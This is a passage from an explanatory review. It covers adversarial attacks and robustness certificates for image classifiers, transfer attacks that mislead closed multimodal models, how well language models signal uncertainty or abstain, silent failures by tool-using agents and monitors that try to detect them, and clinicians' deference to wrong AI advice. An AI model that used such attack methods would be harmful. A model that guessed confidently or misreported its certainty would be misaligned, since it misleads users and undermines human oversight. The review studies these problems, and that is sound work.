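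Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255, ε is 8 brightness steps and α is 3. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 103, then 106, then 109, which clipping reduces to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel next moves to 105.

Running the attack during training adds computation. With three attack steps per image, each training step needs four gradient computations instead of one. The attack also finds a bad alteration but not necessarily the worst one, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, even on the training images.

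### What AutoAttack measures

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two of them follow the gradient as in the training step above but adjust the step size automatically. One is designed to raise the loss, and the other to produce particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square, alters random square patches and needs no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the share of test images they still classify correctly after all four attacks.

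Testing robustness with a single attack can be very misleading. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a face-recognition network with a privacy defence that classified 95% of unaltered images correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 (about 8/255), its accuracy was 88.8% under the Square attack, 16.9% under FAB and 0.9% under each of two gradient attacks, and it classified no image correctly under all four.

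A successful attack proves that an image is not safe at that budget, but an image that survives may still be vulnerable to another attack. AutoAttack's figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy on the test images.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example of how a gradient attack can miss an existing error. One altered version of an image cut the right label's probability to 30.3%, but no other label had more than 20.2%, so the model's answer stayed right. Another version left the right label at 34.7% but raised a wrong one to 57.5%. The first version has the higher loss, 1.196 against 1.057, because the loss depends only on the right label's probability. An attack that only maximises the loss would therefore select the first version and miss the second, which makes the model answer wrongly.

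AutoAttack was a large improvement on earlier attacks. According to Talluri, its creators used it in 2020 to retest more than 50 defended models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. A later attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much AutoAttack still misses. They ran a large pool of attacks on each model and recorded the smallest successful change found for each image. They then scored each attack by how closely it matched these results over a range of budgets. When the change to each pixel value was limited, new combinations of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models not used to choose the combinations. But AutoAttack scored at least 98.3 out of 100 on all 13, so the known gap is small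 for this type of change. Attacks outside the pool could still reveal a larger gap.

Model rankings also depend on the choice of budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, all ten ImageNet models in their comparison moved by at least two places. Robust accuracy counts a wrong answer as an error whether or not a confidence threshold would have flagged it, so it doesn't measure silent failure directly.

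### The most robust classifiers and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with models trained in the standard way. The table shows the most robust listed model on each benchmark and, for comparison, the most accurate standard model.

| Data and budget | Robust model, clean images | Robust model, under AutoAttack | Best standard model, clean images |
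|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in Euclidean length | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four robust models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a network more robust after training. The leaderboard listed nothing newer in July 2026, so more robust models may exist elsewhere.

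On 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best standard model makes about 50 errors and the most robust one about 640. Under attack, the robust model gets about 2,470 wrong, while an ordinary network can get nearly all of them wrong. The robust model is therefore a good choice for a system with determined attackers, but a system without any would make about 590 more errors per 10,000 images for protection it doesn't need. Resistance to attacks is also a poor predictor of performance on ordinary unfamiliar images.

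Part of the gap comes from differences in network design and training data. When Bunzel compared robust models with standard ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The average for CIFAR-100 was 17.5 points, but this is probably too high. For at least one CIFAR-100 model, the comparison uses a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which a similar network achieved on the much easier CIFAR-10. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 average is 14.0 points.

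### More data, larger models and more computation

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much larger networks and more synthetic training images could improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10. According to Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the study found that robust accuracy rises with both but levels off near 90%. That figure is a projection, and the best listed model has reached 75%. One reason for the plateau is that the permitted changes sometimes make an image misleading to people too, so the original label is no longer clearly right. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), including Bartoldson, cite the 2024 study in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* as evidence that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient.

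Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on visible alterations such as geometric masks, pasted objects and blur. They made the alterations without using any knowledge of the models, so the results are closer to ordinary distribution shift than to a worst-case attack. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the share of successful alterations by 3.2 percentage points on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4. Under the formula fitted for data, the share falls only from 36% to 23% across the full 18,000-fold range of training-set sizes. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects overlap and can't be added.

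The choice of data also seems to matter. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did no better. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on masked images. This protected it against new mask shapes but not new colours, so the protection did not extend far beyond the alterations used in training.

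Another option is to use more computation for each answer. Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in free text, can do this by reasoning at length first. In an earlier test that McDonald and colleagues describe, images altered to fool a different system misled OpenAI's o1-v 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked image. They tested this on InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Longer reasoning barely improved the model's robustness with its original image encoder, but helped significantly after adversarial training of the encoder. One attacked image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With the robust encoder, the model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. With the original encoder,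 it mentioned the snout four times and concluded that it was absent, which led to a wrong answer.

In a comparison of three related models, accuracy under attack depended heavily on training. The standard model answered none of the questions about images correctly. A version with an adversarially trained encoder answered 23% correctly, and one that used adversarial training throughout answered 61% correctly.

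### Attacks on current multimodal models

Companies keep the parameters of most leading multimodal models secret. An attacker can still alter an image until open models mistake it for a chosen target, then submit it to a closed model, hoping the error transfers.

In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested transferable adversarial attacks on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6 (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). They altered 1,000 images by up to 16/255 per pixel value and asked each model to describe them. An attack counted as successful if another language model gave the descriptions of the altered image and the target image a similarity score of at least 0.5. On average, 66.7% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

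The success rate depends heavily on this threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a different attack on slightly older models and required a score of 0.9. Only 3% to 15% of attacks succeeded. The attacker rarely gets a description that fully matches the target, but a much looser match is enough to mislead a user. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

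Question answering gives a clearer measure because the questions have known answers. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Changes of up to 16/255 cut the models' average accuracy on questions about images from 60.7% to 16.1%. On the description task, the attack succeeded 81.4% of the time at 16/255 and 47.7% at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

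More reasoning did not reliably help here either. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded slightly more often with high reasoning effort (70%) than without reasoning (64%).

In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues on six models, cleaning up the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 60.5%. They had not adapted the attack to this filter, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

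These studies count wrong descriptions and answers whether or not the output included any sign of doubt. They show that current models are still easy to mislead, but not how many of the errors would be silent.

### Do robust models categorise as people do?

Attacks on robust models often have to change what an image shows. McDonald and colleagues tried to make several models describe a football as a cube. Noise that left the ball's shape intact fooled the standard model, but the attack on the most robust model turned the ball into something like a cube. This suggests robust models rely on the same evidence as people.

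The study by Reznik and colleagues counts against that idea. On images built to make two robust classifiers confident in different labels, each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched each participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

The four classifiers' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% for perturbations of up to 4/255, but their agreement with people ranged only from 48.6% to 51.3%. When the analysis also accounted for how confident people and models were, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive match with people.

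A model can therefore resist small changes around familiar images and still be confidently wrong about other images that most people classify alike.

### Certificates from random noise

A certificate proves that no harmful change to the input exists within a stated distance, rather than searching for one. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, with standard deviation σ in each input value, and returns the label that f gives most often.

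Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) puts it, smoothing converts a probabilistic separation between classes into a deterministic guarantee.

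The proof works because moving the input by a distance d only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, which still mostly overlaps the original cloud. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two are equal when d = R, so the top label stays ahead at any shorter distance. The proof doesn't depend on how f works internally.

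Suppose σ is 0.25, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, the radius is 0.125 × 2.93, or about 0.37. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual limit, produces a change of length 1.74, which this certificate doesn't cover. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers less than two brightness steps per value.

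In practice, the system estimates p_A from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. If f labels all of 1,000 copies "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", the radius is 0.95. Because the bound comes from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each answer requires many runs of the network. More noise allows larger radii but also hides details that f needs to get the answer right.

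On a labelled test set, the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, apart from sampling error. AutoAttack's figure for the same classifier would be an upper bound. Programs called verifiers produce other kinds of certificate by analysing the network directly. Talluri notes that researchers have found bugs in three established verifiers, so a user also has to trust the software that produces the proof.

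### What a certificate can signal

Unlike robust accuracy, a certified radius is computed for a single answer and doesn't require the correct label, so a deployed system could report one with each answer.

A certified radius could rule out an attack as the cause of an error. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.3, and the system certifies its answer within a radius of 0.37 around the image it receives. The original image lies within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack did not cause the error.

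*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) also describes certificates that bound the model's confidence within a given radius of the input. If the upper bound for a flagged input is below the alarm threshold, no change within that radius can stop the input from being flagged.

But a certificate, as the same paper defines it, guarantees only that the model's top label at x is also its top label at every other point in the ball. It doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant. It correctly calls one lesion benign on 90% of noisy copies, and wrongly calls another benign on 99%. The certified radius is 0.32 for the right answer and 0.58 for the wrong one, so a user who judged answers by their radius would trust the wrong one more.

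A certificate doesn't show that an input is familiar either. A classifier trained only on cats, dogs and foxes may label nearly every noisy copy of a teapot a fox, which gives the teapot a large certified radius. For ReLU networks, this must happen far from the training data in almost every direction. Hein and colleagues described how the leading class's lead grows with distance. Eventually the lead is much larger than any change caused by noise of a fixed size. The noise then almost never changes the answer, and with 1,000 copies the certificate reaches its maximum radius of 0.62.

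## Do language models signal when they are likely to be wrong?

A certificate shows that small changes to an input won't alter a classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so they can also express uncertainty in words. Signs that a model is likely to be wrong can come from the probabilities it computes while writing, a confidence level included in its answer, or a refusal to answer. These signals can conflict for the same answer.

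### Token probabilities, stated confidence and abstention

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. If a question has options A to D, the probabilities of the four letters work much like a classifier's softmax confidence. Token probabilities are harder to use for longer answers, because the model could phrase the same claim in many ways and each wording gets only part of the probability. Companies often withhold these numbers from users.

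Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes in its reply when the user asks for one. This number does not have to match the token probabilities. Abstention is a reply such as "I don't know" in place of an answer.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared token probabilities, stated confidence and decisions to abstain. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning and rated their confidence. In a separate stage, each model was shown its own answer and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or abstain. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether the model would later abstain than whether its answer was right.

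This could simply be because models abstain when their stated confidence is low, even if that confidence reflects only the evidence for the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness little better than chance. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness. A stated confidence of 90% thus seems to reflect the model's readiness to give the answer more than its chance of being right.

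### Why grading can reward a guess

Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The researchers proved that the share of false statements such a model produces, err, is linked to how well its own probabilities can sort valid statements from false ones:

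err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the error rate of that sorting on an equal mix of valid and false statements, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, respectively. δ measures miscalibration, which the researchers argue is small after pretraining. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the sorting is wrong 20% of the time, at least about 40% of the model's statements will be false.

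True and false statements are hardest to tell apart when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

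The bound allows for models that don't hallucinate. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate the training text very poorly. OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable in its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, because models can abstain.

Later training is supposed to reduce hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose models A and B can both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, A abstains, while B guesses and is right 20% of the time. B gets 76 answers right and 24 wrong. The table shows how their scores change if a benchmark deducts k points for each wrong answer.

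| Penalty k | Model A (abstains) | Model B (guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 4 | 70 | −20 |

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). Answering therefore beats abstaining on average only if p is above k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses k = 4 to score systems that answer from retrieved documents, which puts the threshold at 80%. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can never lower the score.

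The calculation shows that accuracy-only grading gives developers a reason to produce models that guess, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the analysis attributes hallucination to both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but doesn't separate their effects experimentally.

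### Does stating the penalty help?

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, the same team later proposed telling the model how its answers will be scored. In one version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Four leading models abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

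Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether smaller open models follow such a rule. The 12 models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from different stages of four training recipes. With t at 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention further, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

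In another test, Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so the models only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following the rule exactly. A high abstention rate can therefore be a response to the prompt's wording, and doesn't show that a model is weighing its chance of error.

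### How confident are the wrong answers?

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) audited one leading model from each of six companies on the work of a junior financial analyst. Sánchez wrote 41 questions that required combining facts from a folder of invented documents. The models searched the folder with software tools and had to give an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Sánchez ran each question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with many irrelevant ones added.

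The irrelevant documents lowered accuracy from 83–89% to 68–81%. In this condition, 167 wrong answers came with a numerical confidence. The confidence was 80 or more for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15 (9%).

The 72% depends heavily on the grading. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Provisional corrected scoring lowers the share to about 50%. The audit also gave no credit for abstaining, so it doesn't show whether the models would have abstained if given the option.

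The 72% figure means that 72% of the wrong answers were confident, not that 72% of the confident answers were wrong. Sánchez's detailed figures for two of the models show how an alarm on every answer with confidence below 80 would have performed in the harder condition.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 5 | 95 | 6 |
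| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 2 | 97 | 0 |

The other 18 and 24 wrong answers would have been silent failures. A higher threshold would not have helped much with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers had an average confidence of 98%, but only 81% were right.

The test in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five statements describes what the earlier court held. Demir let the model abstain by adding "none of these" as a sixth option, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct statement with a similar one from another case.

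In an October pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna also had to state its confidence in each answer. When no statement was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was somewhat informative, since treating answers below 0.90 as abstentions removed many of the wrong choices. But finding a threshold that works requires labelled cases.

In the main study, these models weren't asked how confident they were. When no statement was correct, the six text-generating models still chose one in 38% to 86% of cases. Most were small, cheap models, and all but one ran with reasoning at the lowest setting above "none", so these rates may not apply to the most capable systems.

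Demir also tested four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong statement in only 30% of the cases where no statement was correct. But it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had a correct answer, while none of the text-generating models abstained on more than 8% of them.

These probabilities are not fully reliable either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had five decision models and GPT-6 Sol judge whether 9,852 texts contained particular kinds of hallucination. The decision models were overconfident, though less so than the GPT-6 models, and their confidence only moderately distinguished right judgements from wrong ones.

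### Predicting success on open problems

A model may also have to predict whether it can solve a problem before trying. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that already had solutions or were badly stated. The table shows the results for the other 87.

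| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 expected solutions, but the model found 9, all with computer-checked proofs. The probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems given at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest. Someone with limited computing time would therefore have done better to start with the problems given the highest probabilities.

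With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, especially because some of the solved problems shared a method. Selecting problems with high estimates also favours overconfidence. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the selected problems will include more of those it overrated. These errors are poor forecasts rather than silent failures in the usual sense, because the model didn't claim to have solved the 75 problems that remained open.

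### Evidence of progress

Some models now state their confidence quite well. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about physical situations, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875.

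Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access but only one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation.

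The human comparison involves one person, and a difference of 0.002 is too small to matter. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, not just on good confidence estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Varying the stated confidence between answers roughly halved the volunteer's score and reduced Gemini's by 28%, so the volunteer's confidence was more informative about which answers were right.

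On one unusual task, a newer OpenAI model's confidence also matched its accuracy much more closely than an older model's did. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten texts about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest writer's text was the most formal, so style was a misleading clue. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, a gap of 60 percentage points before rounding. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, a gap of 1 percentage point. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions across the study, while GPT-4o never did.

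GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence did not help identify its errors. Across four versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was −0.015, practically zero. Calibration varied widely among other recent models. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was overconfident, with 23% accuracy and 88% confidence. The study used only three texts, so it can't establish a general trend.

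Comparing results for GPT-5.6 Sol across studies shows how much calibration depends on the task.

| Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts to writers (Lee) | 64% | 63% |
| Financial questions with irrelevant documents (Sánchez) | 98% | 79% |
| Forecasting success on open conjectures, Ultra version (Khaitan and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |

The strict grader may have made the 79% somewhat too low, but the differences are far too large for that to explain. Good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

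### Agents that fail without an error message

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and web services. It can fail silently when a tool returns bad data. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes "silent drops", in which a web service ignores one of the conditions in a request but returns a normal-looking reply. A search for hotels under $100 might return hotels at any price.

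*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents with tools that returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error code. The best agent overall, based on DeepSeek, scored 29 out of 40 on these faults, and one based on Llama scored 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five reported a 2011 census figure as current, although the data included the year.

Automatic checks can catch some of these failures. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built simulations of factories. Every failed attempt that didn't hit a preset limit was silent, meaning the simulation ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Eight checks on the simulations' behaviour flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors. One check, for workers who were busy while their station was stopped, caught all 15 errors of that kind, but the eight together caught only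 one of the other 15.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, define a silent failure as a run in which the agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. In their test collection, SILENT-Bench, agents built on the open model Llama 3.1 serve simulated airline and shop customers. A run counts as successful only if the company's database ends up in the correct state, whatever the agent told the customer.

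Of 660 runs, 596 failed. The researchers replayed the failed runs to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, often with a polite message handing the customer over to a person.

Their detector compares the agent's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes just before each action, with those from successful runs. If h_t is the list of d activations at step t, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of each activation in successful runs, the step's score is

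z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

A typical step from a successful run scores about 1, and each run's score is its highest step score. The table compares this detector with simpler signals.

| Signal | AUROC for detecting failed runs |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Verdict of another language model | 0.433 |

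The language model judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its probabilities were no better than chance at ranking successful runs above failed ones. It was given only the transcript, but success depended on the database. A successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one.

Some of the failed runs included a tool error that an ordinary monitor could have detected. When Naagarajan and Streif removed every run with such an error, the AUROC of the internal activations fell to 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

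An agent in real use should fail much less often than these did. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of a classifier with a 2% error rate. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first, not to replace their review.

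## Do people notice when a decision-support tool is wrong?

A monitor can prioritise cases for human review, but the reviewers still have to recognise the wrong answers. Many hospitals rely on this review when they use decision support, which is software that gives people predictions or recommendations to act on. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this kind of review with 223 people who said they worked as doctors.

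Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the participant saw only the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

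| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

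The differences between the two groups of patients were large, at 0.69 to 0.95 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. In the first experiment, participants withheld a useful drug from many people it would have helped. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked. The AI labels explain only part of the second mistake, because people also overrate useless treatments without AI when most patients recover anyway. The experiment had no group without labels, so only the gap between the two ratings can be attributed to them.

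The participants' own choices also hid some of the evidence. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, only because more of them got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a participant had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, the average participant left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is a small sample for learning that they recover just as often without the drug.

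Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their findings to real clinics, where doctors also have a patient's history and test results. They didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and they suspect that a label such as "experimental" would have made people take the outcomes more seriously.

### Why people defer

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* defines automation bias as the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. The bias does harm when someone accepts a wrong suggestion in a case they would otherwise have got right.

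Accepting a wrong suggestion can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and a tool is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The tool alone is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The tool is therefore right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79%. A doctor who always defers to the tool will be right 90% of the time instead of 70%, but will catch none of its errors.

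Now suppose the images come from a new scanner, on which the tool is right only half the time. Only the doctor is right in 35% of cases and only the tool in 15%, so the doctor is right in 70% of their disagreements. But a silent failure gives no warning that the tool has become less reliable, so a doctor who doesn't know this will keep deferring to it. A user who has formed no view of the case is even worse off, because there is no disagreement to notice.

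Doctors may also have legal reasons to defer to an AI tool. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI tool could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Several experiments gave clinicians more information than a label. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study of respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues and a trial by Qazi and colleagues that used written cases. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial that tested whether people could spot bone loss between the roots of teeth on X-rays.

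| Task | Participants | Comparison | With AI advice that was wrong or contained errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cancers that the AI had missed | Radiologists | 71% found without AI | 39% found |
| Diagnosing acute respiratory failure | 457 clinicians | 73.0% accuracy without AI | 61.7% |
| Reasoning through six written cases | 44 physicians | 84.9% score with accurate advice | 73.3% |
| Spotting bone loss around teeth | 60 dental faculty members and 62 students | 87.8% accuracy without AI | 84.0% with marks on the image, 84.4% with text |

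The mammography result is the largest, and eye tracking suggests a reason for it. When the AI had marked nothing suspicious, radiologists fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time. The absence of a mark seems to have affected how much evidence they gathered, not just how they weighed it. The result doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose a test set with many errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases had false negatives and 14 had false positives.

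All 44 physicians in the trial with written cases had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of them, three of the six AI suggestions contained errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, the average gap of 11.6 points between the groups implies an average loss of about 23 points on each case with an error. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

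The dental trial is much weaker evidence of harm than its headline suggests, because the overall difference was not statistically significant. But students who saw marks on the image agreed significantly more often with wrong suggestions on some difficult cases. Faculty members who saw the same marks reported less confidence afterwards than the students did. The trial was a simulation with prepared cases, and a difference on a few selected teeth may not recur.

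### Errors in drafted documents

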